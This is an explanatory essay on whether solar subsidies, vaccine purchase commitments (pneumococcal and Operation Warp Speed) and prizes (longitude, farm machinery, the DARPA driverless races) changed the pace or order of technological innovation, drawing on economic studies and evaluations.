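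Gerarden built a model of 15 manufacturers that made about 70% of conventional silicon panels. Gerarden used sales in Germany, Japan, the United States and the rest of the world to estimate how buyers responded to prices and subsidies, and inferred each firm's costs from its market share. In the model, a firm pays about $109 million each time it improves the efficiency of its panels, so it invests only when it expects enough sales to recover the money. Gerarden then reran the model without the subsidies to see how the firms' decisions would change.

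The effect of subsidies on solar sales is much better established than their effect on costs. Without subsidies, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity, assuming costs had fallen just as they did. When the model also allowed for less innovation without subsidies, the figure rose to 78%, and panel prices fell only about a third as much. But the model covers only improvements in efficiency, which explain between 3% and 32% of the fall in production costs over the period. The second result therefore depends on an assumption, which Gerarden calls "somewhat speculative", that subsidies encouraged all other savings in the same proportion. Allowing for innovation raises the estimated economic benefits of subsidies by 116% to 139% with that assumption, but by only 4% without it.

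These results are hard to check by comparing countries with and without subsidies. Manufacturers sold the same improved panels everywhere, so countries without subsidies still benefited from those of their neighbours. In the model, 86% of the additional solar capacity from innovation prompted by German subsidies was outside Germany.

### Energy prices and the choice of what to invent

Studies of patents can show more directly whether inventors changed direction. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether expensive energy leads people to invent ways of saving or replacing it. Popp counted energy patents as a share of all American patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a shift toward energy, and used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was to later inventors.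 A 1999 draft of the paper describes the method in detail.

Popp found a long-run elasticity of 0.354 across 11 technologies, meaning that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually increased energy patenting by about 3.5%. More than half the effect came within five years, according to *Energy, the Environment, and Technological Change* (Popp, Newell and Jaffe, 2009). Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp's explanation is that inventors had used up the easier ideas.

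A 2016 study of car manufacturers by Philippe Aghion and colleagues provides better evidence on the order in which technologies arrive, because it follows two rival technologies. Popp's *Environmental policy and innovation* (2019) reports that when fuel prices rose by 10%, firms produced nearly 10% more patents for clean technologies such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer for conventional engines. Higher prices redirected research as well as increasing it. Government research subsidies had little effect.

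Aghion and colleagues also found that firms tended to continue with what they already knew. Firms with more clean patents went on to produce more of them, and firms surrounded by inventors of conventional engines did less clean research. But Popp notes that a firm's own experience with conventional engines also increased its clean patenting, by less than half as much as clean experience did. Some of the apparent path dependence may therefore reflect capable firms inventing more of everything.

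Popp's review describes a study by Noailly and Smeets of more than 5,000 European firms between 1978 and 2006. The study found that renewable energy's share of patents in electricity technologies rose mainly because specialist renewable firms entered the field and specialist fossil-fuel firms left. Firms that worked on both remained largely committed to fossil fuels. A subsidy may therefore change the order in which technologies arrive more by attracting new firms than by redirecting existing ones.

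### Research grants or subsidised buyers

A government with a limited budget has to choose between paying for research and paying for sales. Bettencourt, Trancik and Kaur (2012), in *Determinants of the Pace of Global Innovation in Energy Technologies*, compared the two using about 73,000 energy patents from 1970 to 2009. They fitted this equation:

P = P₀ × R^α × C^β

Here P is the cumulative number of patents, R is cumulative public research funding, and C is cumulative production, a proxy for market size. P₀ is a constant, and α and β measure how strongly patents respond to R and C. If α were 0.4 and β 0.6, for example, doubling research funding alone would raise patents by 32%, and doubling production alone would raise them by 52%. Doubling both would double patents, and an increase in either one makes the other more productive.

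Patenting in most technologies responded more to market growth than to public research, though for wind the two were about equally important. Research funding alone could not explain why solar patents grew by 13% a year between 2004 and 2009. Nuclear fission had high public research funding throughout, but its market grew slowly and patenting stayed low. Research funding, production and patents all tended to rise together, so the equation's close fit is only moderate evidence that funding and production caused the rise in patents.

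*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (Hötte, 2023) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It traced sales and patent citations among 307 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012. An industry patented more and its sales grew when the industries whose patents it cited became more inventive. Growing demand had no such effect. But "research" in this study mostly means the inventions of other industries, so the study does not compare government grants with subsidies for buyers. It also measures how much each industry invented, not which of two rival products came first.

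The two results are compatible for solar. Panel manufacturers built on chipmakers' knowledge of silicon, as Hötte's findings would suggest, and subsidised demand later made it worthwhile to build large factories and improve the product. Public research was most useful while there was hardly any market. In 1957, when solar electricity cost $300,000 per megawatt-hour, subsidies for buyers would have bought very little of it, but by 2000 a guaranteed price could attract many customers.

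### Solar and its rivals

Nuclear and wind power both came into wide use before solar, so the subsidies did not reverse that order. The order did change if arrival means becoming the cheapest source of new electricity. Solar started out much more expensive, but Nemet reports that by 2019 it was cheaper in sunny places than any other form of electricity. According to ITIF, the International Energy Agency listed solar panels in 2020 as one of only six technologies, out of 46, that were on track to meet climate goals.

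None of these studies estimates whether solar would have overtaken nuclear and wind without subsidies. Nuclear power fell behind despite plenty of public research money, so a lack of government support for nuclear cannot fully explain solar's lead. Solar panels are also small and standardised, which lets factories improve them over many production runs and might eventually have put solar ahead under quite different policies. Wind had growing markets too, and its patents increased even faster than solar's, by 19% a year between 2004 and 2009, so clean power as a whole seems to have arrived sooner, rather than solar taking wind's place. The case for a change in order is stronger between clean and fossil technologies, since higher energy prices moved inventors from fossil to clean.

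Solar's lead over other clean sources has no clear start date, but panel costs give a rough idea of how much the pace changed. They fell by about 9% a year from 1980 to 2001 and 11% a year from 2001 to 2012. At the earlier rate, panels would have reached their 2012 cost about three years later. This probably understates the effect of policy, because Japanese rebates and American research funding had already contributed to the earlier decline. Gerarden's more speculative estimate implies a larger effect, that panels in 2015 would have cost perhaps three times as much without subsidies after 2010. Even with this support, solar took six decades to become cheap, and Nemet thinks governments could have shortened that time.

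Policy may also have changed the order within solar power. Conventional silicon panels made up about 88% of world production between 2010 and 2015, and ITIF argues that China's expansion undermined alternative designs, such as thin film, which captures sunlight with a much thinner layer of material. A subsidy for any solar electricity favours the panel that is already cheapest, which adds to its lead. In 2012 Nemet recommended shifting some support from sales to research on thin film and other new designs. American import tariffs may have helped thin film by making imported silicon panels more expensive. Jain Family Institute's *A Tale of Two Solar Technologies* (2024) considers this interpretation, but also cites research finding that the tariffs raised domestic costs and slowed the adoption of solar power.

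## Advance purchase commitments for vaccines

Solar subsidies enlarged an existing market, but vaccines for diseases that mostly kill children in poor countries have far fewer paying customers, because the families and governments that need them can pay very little. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to create a market for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2020 the United States ordered hundreds of millions of doses of covid vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The pneumococcal programme probably brought vaccines into wide use in poor countries years earlier, but had little effect on when they were invented. The covid programme sped up several types of vaccine at once, but probably did not change which type came first.

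### Why firms hold back

A firm may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and factories before it sells any doses of a vaccine. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain why poor countries give firms little reason to invest. Their governments have small budgets. Vaccinated people also protect their neighbours, who then have less reason to pay for a vaccine. And once a vaccine exists, politicians press the maker to lower its price.

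Economists call this last difficulty the hold-up problem. Before building a factory, a firm needs to expect a price that will cover the cost of building it. Once the factory is built, the buyer can bargain the price down to slightly more than the cost of production, because the firm would rather sell at that price than not sell at all. A firm that foresees this may drop the vaccine or build only enough capacity for rich countries. Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2011), add that spare capacity can weaken a firm's position when it negotiates with richer customers.

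Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the advance market commitment in 2004 as a way around this. Donors fix the terms before firms invest, so nobody can bargain the price down afterwards. A prize, another form of pull funding, pays for the invention itself, but an advance market commitment pays only when countries take the doses. Gavi's *How it works* describes the terms of the pneumococcal programme, which Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, ran with the World Bank and UNICEF:

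1. The World Health Organization sets out what the vaccine must do, including which strains it must cover, and an independent committee decides whether a product qualifies.
2. The firm promises to supply a set number of doses every year for ten years.
3. The firm accepts a maximum price of $3.50 a dose. The receiving country pays a small part and Gavi pays the rest.
4. Donors add another $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses, until the firm has used up its share of the $1.5 billion.

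Suppose a firm spends $200 million on a factory and then makes 100 million doses, which cost $3 each to produce. If it sells them at $3.50 each, it earns $50 million above production costs, which is $150 million less than it spent on the factory. A top-up of $3.50 per dose raises those earnings to $400 million, which covers the factory and leaves a profit of $200 million.

The real top-up covered fewer doses, and its size depended on how much the firm promised to supply:

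firm's share of the fund = $1.5 billion × doses promised per year ÷ 200 million

Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 15% of that, or 30 million doses a year for ten years, so each could collect up to $225 million. That was enough to top up the price of about 64 million of each firm's 300 million doses.

Linking the money to the amount supplied was a late addition to the design, and Snyder and colleagues used a simple economic model to show why it was needed. In their model, a firm with no competitors would build capacity for only 55 million doses a year without the link, because it would still collect the whole fund, just more slowly. The link would raise its supply to the full 200 million. Three rival firms would supply the full amount with or without the link, but the designers could not count on having three.

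The contracts still left firms with a risk, because firms had to supply the promised doses if Gavi asked for them, but Gavi did not have to buy them all. In the model, a firm that thought full demand and no demand equally likely would refuse to take part. UNICEF therefore guaranteed to buy 20% of the promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. In the model, these guarantees were enough to restore the full supply.

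### Near and far targets

Kremer and Glennerster were thinking mainly of diseases such as malaria, which had no vaccine. A working group that began meeting in 2003 shifted the focus to pneumococcus, which was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, already sold a vaccine against seven strains. GSK and Wyeth were also testing vaccines that covered more of the strains common in poor countries, so donors could expect quick results.

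Kremer and colleagues distinguish technologically distant targets from close ones, because a commitment has to solve different problems in each case.

| | Distant target, such as malaria in 2004 | Close target, such as pneumococcus in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Main work left to do | research | building enough factory capacity |
| What the firm knows better than the donor | whether the vaccine is likely to work | how much it costs to make |
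| Specifying the product | difficult, because needs may change | fairly easy |

When a vaccine is far from being developed, it helps if countries pay part of the price, because a vaccine might meet the written specification and still not be what anyone wants, and countries that have to contribute will turn it down. When a vaccine is close to ready, this check matters less, and even a small charge may delay vaccination. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* likewise finds, using a formal model, that the best terms depend heavily on how far development has progressed.

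Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might bring larger benefits, but political incentives favour close ones. Firms with a nearly finished product have more reason to lobby for a commitment, and a politician who supports a distant target may have left office before it succeeds. Donors are therefore most likely to choose products that are already about to arrive, which could limit how much these commitments change the order of invention.

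### The pneumococcal programme

The programme opened in 2009. By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccines, and firms were delivering more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. According to Gavi, coverage in the countries it supports reached 49% in 2019, above the world average of 48%. Low coverage elsewhere held down the world average. Even in 2024, only 23% of children in the World Health Organization's Western Pacific region received the vaccine, compared with 65% in Africa, according to Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026).

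Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the programme, report an estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by 2020. Some children would have received the vaccines without the commitment, so this figure does not measure what the commitment added. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual, but argue that the vaccines were so cost-effective, at $83 per year of healthy life gained, that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it had sped up their use.

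To get some idea of the difference the advance market commitment for the pneumococcal vaccine made, researchers compared that vaccine with the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi paid for both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had a commitment. The researchers rejected five other vaccines as comparisons because three were old products, many rich countries did not use the yellow fever vaccine, and health workers give the HPV vaccine to older children, who are harder to reach.

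For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi countries by coverage worldwide, starting from the year the vaccine first came into use anywhere. The ratio for the pneumococcal vaccine approached 1 almost five years faster. They then asked how many fewer infants would have received it if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine:

missed vaccinations in a year = (pneumococcal ratio − rotavirus ratio) × world pneumococcal coverage × infants in Gavi countries

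Suppose that in some year the ratios are 0.9 and 0.5, world coverage is 40%, and Gavi countries have 80 million infants. The slower spread would then leave out (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.4 × 80 million, or 12.8 million infants. The real figures over nine years add up to 67 million, nearly half of all the children vaccinated through the programme by 2018. If lives saved were proportional to children vaccinated, the faster spread would account for a little over 300,000 of the 700,000.

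That is probably too much to credit to the commitment alone. Snyder and colleagues note that concerns about safety in developing countries and a change in funding priorities may have held back the rotavirus vaccine. If some of the money went to pneumococcus instead, the comparison counts a transfer between vaccines as a gain. The pneumococcal vaccine also had help from earlier campaigns that had persuaded governments of its value and from a strong World Health Organization recommendation, according to Boston Consulting Group's evaluation of the programme, *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015). Gavi itself spent $3.3 billion on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, more than twice the size of the donors' fund. An ordinary purchasing programme with that much money might have achieved a good part of the same result.

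The evidence that the commitment increased manufacturing capacity is better. Boston Consulting Group interviewed the manufacturers and found that GSK and Pfizer had already planned some expansion, but added capacity for Gavi countries because of the commitment. The seven-strain vaccine had taken nine years to get from rich countries to Gavi countries, while the newer vaccines took one year. Part of this improvement would have happened anyway, because the newer vaccines suited poor countries better and their makers had probably always meant to sell them there.

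### Did it lead to new vaccines?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) objected that donors had chosen the wrong disease for a programme meant to encourage research. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 and that poor countries lacked it because of its price. By 2020, Pfizer and GSK had received 82% of the fund.

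The evaluations support MSF on research. Boston Consulting Group concluded that the commitment had "very little influence" on when new vaccines were ready. GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines both arrived on the timelines the companies had expected before the programme began. GSK had already invested in a factory, and sales of the seven-strain vaccine had reached nearly $2 billion a year by 2006, so neither firm was likely to abandon its vaccine. Gavi's summary of a later evaluation reports no evidence that the commitment sped up work on new vaccines. The commitment did encourage firms to develop multi-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and cost less to fill.

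The search for a third supplier is a harder test of the commitment, because the other candidates were at an earlier stage. Forecasters expected a third supplier by 2015 or 2016, but the Serum Institute of India did not qualify until the end of 2019. It had started work before the commitment and received research grants from the Gates Foundation. By 2015, only one firm, Panacea Biotec, said that the commitment had led it to give its vaccine higher priority, and it had completed only the first stage of trials in children. Even with a guaranteed market, pneumococcal vaccines are unusually hard to make, because the manufacturer has to produce a separate sugar for each strain and attach each one to a protein.

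Waiting for a third supplier also reduced early supply. UNICEF held back part of the expected demand in its early contracts to leave some for a later entrant, and GSK and Pfizer expanded less than they might have. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which, according to MSF, delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. The Serum Institute did eventually offer a lower price of $2 a dose, according to Gavi's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically* (2020).

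Kremer and colleagues agree that little research remained to be done. They argue that a commitment for a vaccine that is close to ready is meant to pay for production capacity, and that without it the newer vaccines would have reached poor countries more slowly. Critics say that $3.50 was well above the cost of production. Kremer and colleagues reply that what matters is the lowest price a firm would accept, which donors did not know, and that offering too little could have left children without any vaccine. If the savings from a $2 price could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower price would have been better only if the chance of firms refusing it was below 1.5%. If the savings could have bought a healthy year for $150, a 25% risk would have been acceptable, so the argument depends heavily on what else donors could do with the money. They also concede that at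 least one of the firms would probably have accepted less.

If this defence is right, the programme brought forward wide use, but that would not show whether larger markets can lead to new vaccines. Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) studied three American policies that had made vaccines more profitable. A 1986 law protected makers of certain childhood vaccines from lawsuits, the government recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991, and its health insurance for older people began to cover flu vaccination in 1993. Finkelstein used difference-in-differences to compare clinical trials of vaccines against the six affected diseases with trials of vaccines against up to 26 others.

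Each affected disease gained about 1.2 new clinical trials a year, from a base of about 0.5. More new vaccines also won approval, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal tests, even after allowing for delays of up to ten years, but the data on these earlier stages were poorer, so she could have missed a small effect. In the first three years, nearly all the extra trials came from firms that already sold vaccines. Finkelstein attributes this to those firms already having workable candidates, which they began testing once the market looked large enough.

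The number of trials for other diseases did not fall, so the policies seem to have added research rather than moved it from one disease to another. But they affected which shelved vaccines reached human trials. A purchase commitment might therefore change the order in which vaccines already developed in the laboratory come into use, even if it does not change what scientists discover.

Finkelstein's results also suggest that the pneumococcal fund was small for a programme meant to encourage research. Firms spent about 6 cents more on research each year for every extra dollar of expected annual sales. If donors had paid out $1.5 billion evenly over ten years, the same rate would imply $9 million of extra research a year, less than the roughly $16 million cost of one clinical trial. This is a rough guide, because the 6-cent rate comes from permanent changes in the American market and the calculation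 leaves out what firms earned from the basic $3.50 price.

The pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines are the clearest case of a possible change in order. The rotavirus vaccine came into use first worldwide, in 2006, two years before Kremer and colleagues begin their count for the pneumococcal vaccine. But the pneumococcal vaccine reached 53 Gavi countries in its first six years there, compared with 19 for the rotavirus vaccine. It therefore probably overtook the rotavirus vaccine in wide use in poor countries, spreading up to five years faster. The programme also brought in new money, which raised the overall pace of vaccination.

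### Operation Warp Speed

The covid pandemic let governments use purchase commitments for vaccines that had only just entered human trials. In May 2020 the United States launched Operation Warp Speed, which combined purchases with push funding for research, trials and factories. Its contracts had no common price cap because the government cared more about speed than price. Pfizer, for example, was to receive about $2 billion for 100 million doses if its vaccine worked. American purchase orders for covid vaccines eventually totaled at least $29 billion.

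Nobody knew which kind of vaccine would succeed, so the government supported two vaccines of each of three types. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a protein from the virus. A viral-vector vaccine delivers similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the protein itself.

| Type | Firms | First human trial by any of these teams | First American authorisation |
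|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Moderna; Pfizer with BioNTech | March 2020 | December 2020 |
| Viral vector | AstraZeneca with Oxford University; Johnson & Johnson | April 2020 | February 2021 |
| Protein | Novavax; Sanofi with GSK | May 2020 | July 2022 |

Operation Warp Speed was probably not the reason mRNA vaccines arrived first. Regulators authorised the three types of vaccine in the order they had entered human trials, and mRNA was already ahead two months before the programme began. The programme also did not obviously favour mRNA. It gave Novavax a contract worth $1.6 billion and Sanofi and GSK one worth up to $2.1 billion, yet their protein vaccines came last.

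Earlier research funding explains the order in which the COVID-19 vaccines arrived better than purchase commitments do. Designers of an mRNA vaccine can start as soon as they know the virus's genetic sequence, but the method was useless until scientists could get fragile mRNA into cells. Decades of publicly funded work helped to produce the tiny fatty particles that do this. Government and university scientists had also found a way to hold a coronavirus protein in a stable shape, which Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and the makers of the mRNA vaccines all used. Because that research helped several types of vaccine, only the work on mRNA and its delivery is likely to have changed the order.

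China had no mRNA vaccine ready, but it had large factories for vaccines made from killed virus, and those vaccines came into wide use there first. This suggests that the order depended on what each country had developed before the pandemic, though the comparison is rough because Chinese regulators also did not approve the foreign mRNA vaccines for general use.

In the United States, mRNA vaccines arrived about eleven weeks before viral vector vaccines and 19 months before protein vaccines. Britain authorised the Oxford vaccine, a viral vector, four weeks after Pfizer's mRNA vaccine. A lead of a few weeks mattered a great deal in a pandemic, but it was too short to keep viral vectors out of use.

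Warp Speed had a stronger effect on pace, although the size of that effect is uncertain. Firms could already expect enormous demand for a covid vaccine, so the government's orders gave them less new information than the pneumococcal commitment had given GSK and Pfizer. Moderna received nearly $1 billion in public money for development as well as a purchase order. Pfizer took no American research money, although its partner BioNTech had support from the German government. The two vaccines won American authorisation a week apart, which suggests that a large company could manage without American development money but is weak evidence about whether Moderna could have. Warp Speed's money probably made the most difference in manufacturing. Firms normally wait for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, but the government's contracts let them start during the trials, so doses were ready to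 ship when the regulator authorised them.

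## Prizes, from longitude to driverless cars

Unlike the vaccine commitments, a prize pays for showing that something works, whether or not anyone buys it afterwards. Governments and learned societies have offered prizes for finding longitude at sea, for better farm machinery and for self-driving vehicles. The prizes attracted many people to these problems and probably sped up some of the work, but there is little sign that they changed which technology came first.

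### What a prize fixes and what it leaves open

The organisers of a prize must specify the result they want, how they will test it and what they will pay. They can leave open who does the work and by what method. Prizes therefore suit a funder who knows what is needed but cannot tell which approach will succeed.

In 2005 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles. According to the agency's report to Congress, DARPA (2006), a vehicle had to cross 132 miles of desert in under ten hours with nobody controlling it. It could weigh up to 20 tons and run on tires, treads or legs, but it could not carry animals. Even rules this open favour some methods over others. Guide wires laid along a road can also make a vehicle steer itself, but no team could win that way because DARPA revealed the route only two hours before the start.

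It makes sense for a team to enter when

chance of winning × prize + other benefits > cost of taking part.

DARPA received 195 applications for a single $2 million prize. If every team had the same chance, each could expect about $10,000, far less than the cost of a robotic car. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes a similar case in private spaceflight, where 26 teams together spent more than $100 million pursuing a $10 million prize. Most entrants must have cared more about other benefits, such as publicity and a product to sell, than about the prize money. A prize can therefore bring in much more research than the funder pays for, but the losers bear most of the cost, and people without savings or sponsors may be unable to enter.

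### Finding longitude at sea

The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so sailors can work out how far east or west they are by comparing local time with the time at a known place. They can get local time from the sun, but the time at the known place is harder to find at sea. One solution is a clock that keeps accurate time on a moving ship. The other is the method of lunar distances, in which sailors measure the Moon's position against the stars and look up the time in tables that predict the Moon's movements.

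Both ideas were older than the British prize. According to MacTutor's *English attack on the Longitude Problem*, a Frenchman proposed the lunar method to Charles II's government in the 1670s. Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) reports that in the same decade the government promised Robert Hooke large sums to disclose improvements to clocks. Isaac Newton called the known methods "true in the theory, but difficult to execute".

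In 1714 Parliament offered rewards for any method of finding longitude that worked. The rewards started at £10,000 for accuracy to within one degree and rose to £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree (Map Happenings, 2022). The top reward, £20,000 for half a degree, was worth more than 600 years of a skilled tradesman's wages, according to AIP's *Book spotlight* (2025). Half a degree corresponds to two minutes of time, so a clock that lost three seconds a day would reach that limit in 40 days.

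For 23 years the prize commissioners received only weak proposals, and they rejected more than a hundred without meeting formally. They first met in 1737 to consider a sea clock by John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* describes the clock's trial on a voyage to Lisbon the year before. On the way home Harrison correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. The commissioners agreed to pay £500 for a better clock, half of it in advance. Harrison found a fundamental flaw in the second clock and spent 19 years on the third. The fourth, which looked like a large pocket watch, succeeded. When it reached Barbados in 1764 after seven weeks, it was off by 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 miles, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. That was less than a third of the error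 allowed for the top reward.

By then the lunar method worked too. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* records that the commissioners, now known as the Board of Longitude, received accurate lunar tables from the German mathematician Tobias Mayer in 1755 and 1762. The astronomer Nevil Maskelyne tested the method at sea and from 1767 published the *Nautical Almanac*, which gave sailors the predictions they needed to use it.

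The Board paid for both methods. It had already advanced Harrison £2,500 of the reward, and it paid another £7,500 in October 1765 after he agreed to hand over the timekeepers. It would release the other £10,000, less earlier payments, only when other makers had produced timekeepers as good. The Harrisons protested that the 1714 Act had not required this, and Parliament eventually paid much of the rest in 1773. Mayer's widow received £3,000 and the mathematician Leonhard Euler £300 for their contributions to the lunar method, according to Military Wiki's *Board of Longitude*. The quarrel with Harrison arose partly because the Act had specified accuracy, while the navy needed a device that ordinary clockmakers could copy.

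Burton and Nicholas (2017), in *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers (sea clocks). They argue that the prize attracted key inventors, that payments along the way helped fund their research, and that patents, which the prize allowed, encouraged inventors to disclose their methods. In an earlier draft with the same title, Nicholas (2015) reported that the timing of the Board of Longitude's payments had no systematic effect on how many inventors entered the field or how much they patented. Patenting was higher after the Board closed. The evidence that the prize encouraged invention is therefore more about a few important inventors than about the trade as a whole.

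Works in Progress goes further and argues that the Board succeeded mainly by giving grants. The Act had listed "want of money for trials and experiments" among the reasons for the lack of progress, and Harrison lived on the Board's payments for about three decades. Those payments do seem to explain how he was able to finish the work. But he had come to London looking for the reward as well as support, so the large prize may still be the reason the Board had anyone to fund.

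### A century of farm machinery

We can't tell from a single famous case how prizes usually work. Brunt and colleagues studied the competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements and won 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested the entries carefully. For the ploughing trials, its engineer invented an instrument to measure how hard the horses had to pull.

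The researchers divided farm technology into 12 categories and checked whether patents in a category rose when the Society offered prizes for it. The best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation, from tillage and drainage to growing and harvesting crops, and then to preparing crops and animal feed. Inventions are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance. If the Society had instead chosen machines that were already improving fast, its prizes would have looked more effective than they were.

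During the rotation, each additional medal on offer in a category raised the number of patents in that category by about 8%, and each gold medal raised it by 12% to 16%. Doubling the prize money raised it by less than 1%. An additional medal raised by 18% the number of patents whose owners later paid £50 to keep them in force, which were probably the more valuable ones. Some of these estimates weaken when the calculation also accounts for prize money. The Society also offered only 16 gold medals in the century. Over longer periods, the researchers found no clear effect on patents.

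The evidence on entrants also suggests that recognition mattered more than money. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought in 23% more entrants, but raising their average value brought in no more. The typical cash prize covered only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, but a winner could advertise the Society's approval to farmers for years. Other contests have managed with little or no prize money, including one for predicting protein shapes and the later search for quantum-resistant encryption.

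A prize could change the order of inventions by moving people from one problem to another, but there was little sign of this. Of 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation, 95 changed category, and prizes did not make a change measurably more likely. Patents also rose among farm inventors who never entered the competitions. The working paper concluded that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), says it explains part of the increase. Some inventors may have held back finished machines until their category came round, or patented designs only because they were about to show them in public. Because the rotation gave every category a turn, it was better suited to raising the overall pace of invention than to putting one kind of machine ahead.

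Prizes may also affect what people invent afterwards. In a 2013 study, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851, where juries gave medals to inventions that already existed. American patenting in the prize-winning technologies then rose by 40% compared with other exhibits, allowing for earlier trends. A comparison with technologies that appeared on the front page of *Scientific American* suggested that publicity was an important part of the effect.

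Publicity helps only if the judges choose well. In *Going for Gold*, Khan (2021) studied industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874 and found that prizes were unrelated to an invention's commercial success. Winners also tended to come from more privileged backgrounds than patent holders did. The English society's field trials may have made its judgments more reliable, but the two studies measure success differently, so comparing them can't show whether they did.

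### The DARPA races

In the defence act for the 2001 fiscal year, Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA pursued this goal by holding three races for prizes.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | about 55 miles of streets with traffic |
| Vehicles in the final | 15 | 23 | 11 |
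| Finishers | none | 5, four of them within the time limit | 6, four of them within the time limit |
| Best result | about 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | just over 4 hours |
| Prizes | $1 million, unclaimed | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |

In the first race, one vehicle hit a fence and several never left the start. In the second, 19 months later, 22 of the 23 finalists beat the best distance from the first race. DARPA concluded that the vehicles had all been mechanically capable of finishing and that the contest was largely about software. Stanford University's winning car was a modified Volkswagen with software that learned to recognise ground it could drive on. DARPA published every team's technical paper so that competitors could learn from one another.

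The 2007 race was harder in a different way, because vehicles had to merge, pass, park and take turns at intersections. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged the vehicles using the California driver's handbook. Carnegie Mellon University won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech. The Engineer's *Boss wins the race* gives the winner's average speed as about 14 miles an hour.

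The races brought in many people who had not worked for the military. Of the 195 teams that applied in 2005, 160 were new. Entrants in the first race had ranged from high-school students to experienced roboticists. Stanford formed its team in July 2004, a month after DARPA announced the second race, so the prize almost certainly led it to enter. But the team's leader already worked in Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and might have done related research anyway.

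Some teams soon put their work to other uses. The truck maker Oshkosh, whose vehicle finished the 2005 race, put its technology into a military supply truck and demonstrated it the following January. Another team developed a rotating sensor with 64 lasers and looked for military customers. In 2009 Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, started the Google self-driving car project that became Waymo. He recruited engineers from the races, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon.

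### From the races to paid rides

Waymo opened a paid service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 13 years after the last race. The contests had tested a vehicle for a few hours on a course that DARPA controlled. A taxi company has to convince regulators and passengers that its cars are safe over millions of miles, including in very rare situations. DARPA had acknowledged in 2006 that a vehicle that could operate safely in every environment was still some way off.

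Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, although its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars.

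DARPA's *Grand Challenge* credits the races with helping to create the research community that made driverless fleets nearly inevitable. The careers of people like Thrun support this, but DARPA is judging its own programme, and later funding was far larger. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in September 2026 alone, about 500 times what DARPA spent on the 2005 race, including the prize.

### Were the inventions coming anyway?

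A common objection to prizes is that they reward inventions that were about to appear anyway. Works in Progress argues that prizes are better at encouraging refinements than new ideas, and that large sums may have little effect. On this account, most winners were already working on other problems, so prizes divert existing inventors and create few new ones. Some prizes do seem to have gone to work already well under way. At an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876, the English agricultural society's representative saw American harvesting machines that could tie up the cut corn automatically. The society offered a gold medal for such a machine in 1877, judged every entry inadequate, and gave the medal the next year to an improved version by the American maker Cyrus McCormick. The medal may have encouraged the improvements, but McCormick had already built the machine. Mayer, who was born after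 Parliament offered the longitude prize, sent in his lunar tables only after friends insisted.

The objection is weaker for Harrison's clock. The basic idea was generations old, but nobody had made it work at sea, and Harrison needed more than two decades after the Board's first payment to do so. The rotation of the agricultural prizes also weakens the objection, because the Society had fixed their timing without regard to which inventions were nearly ready.

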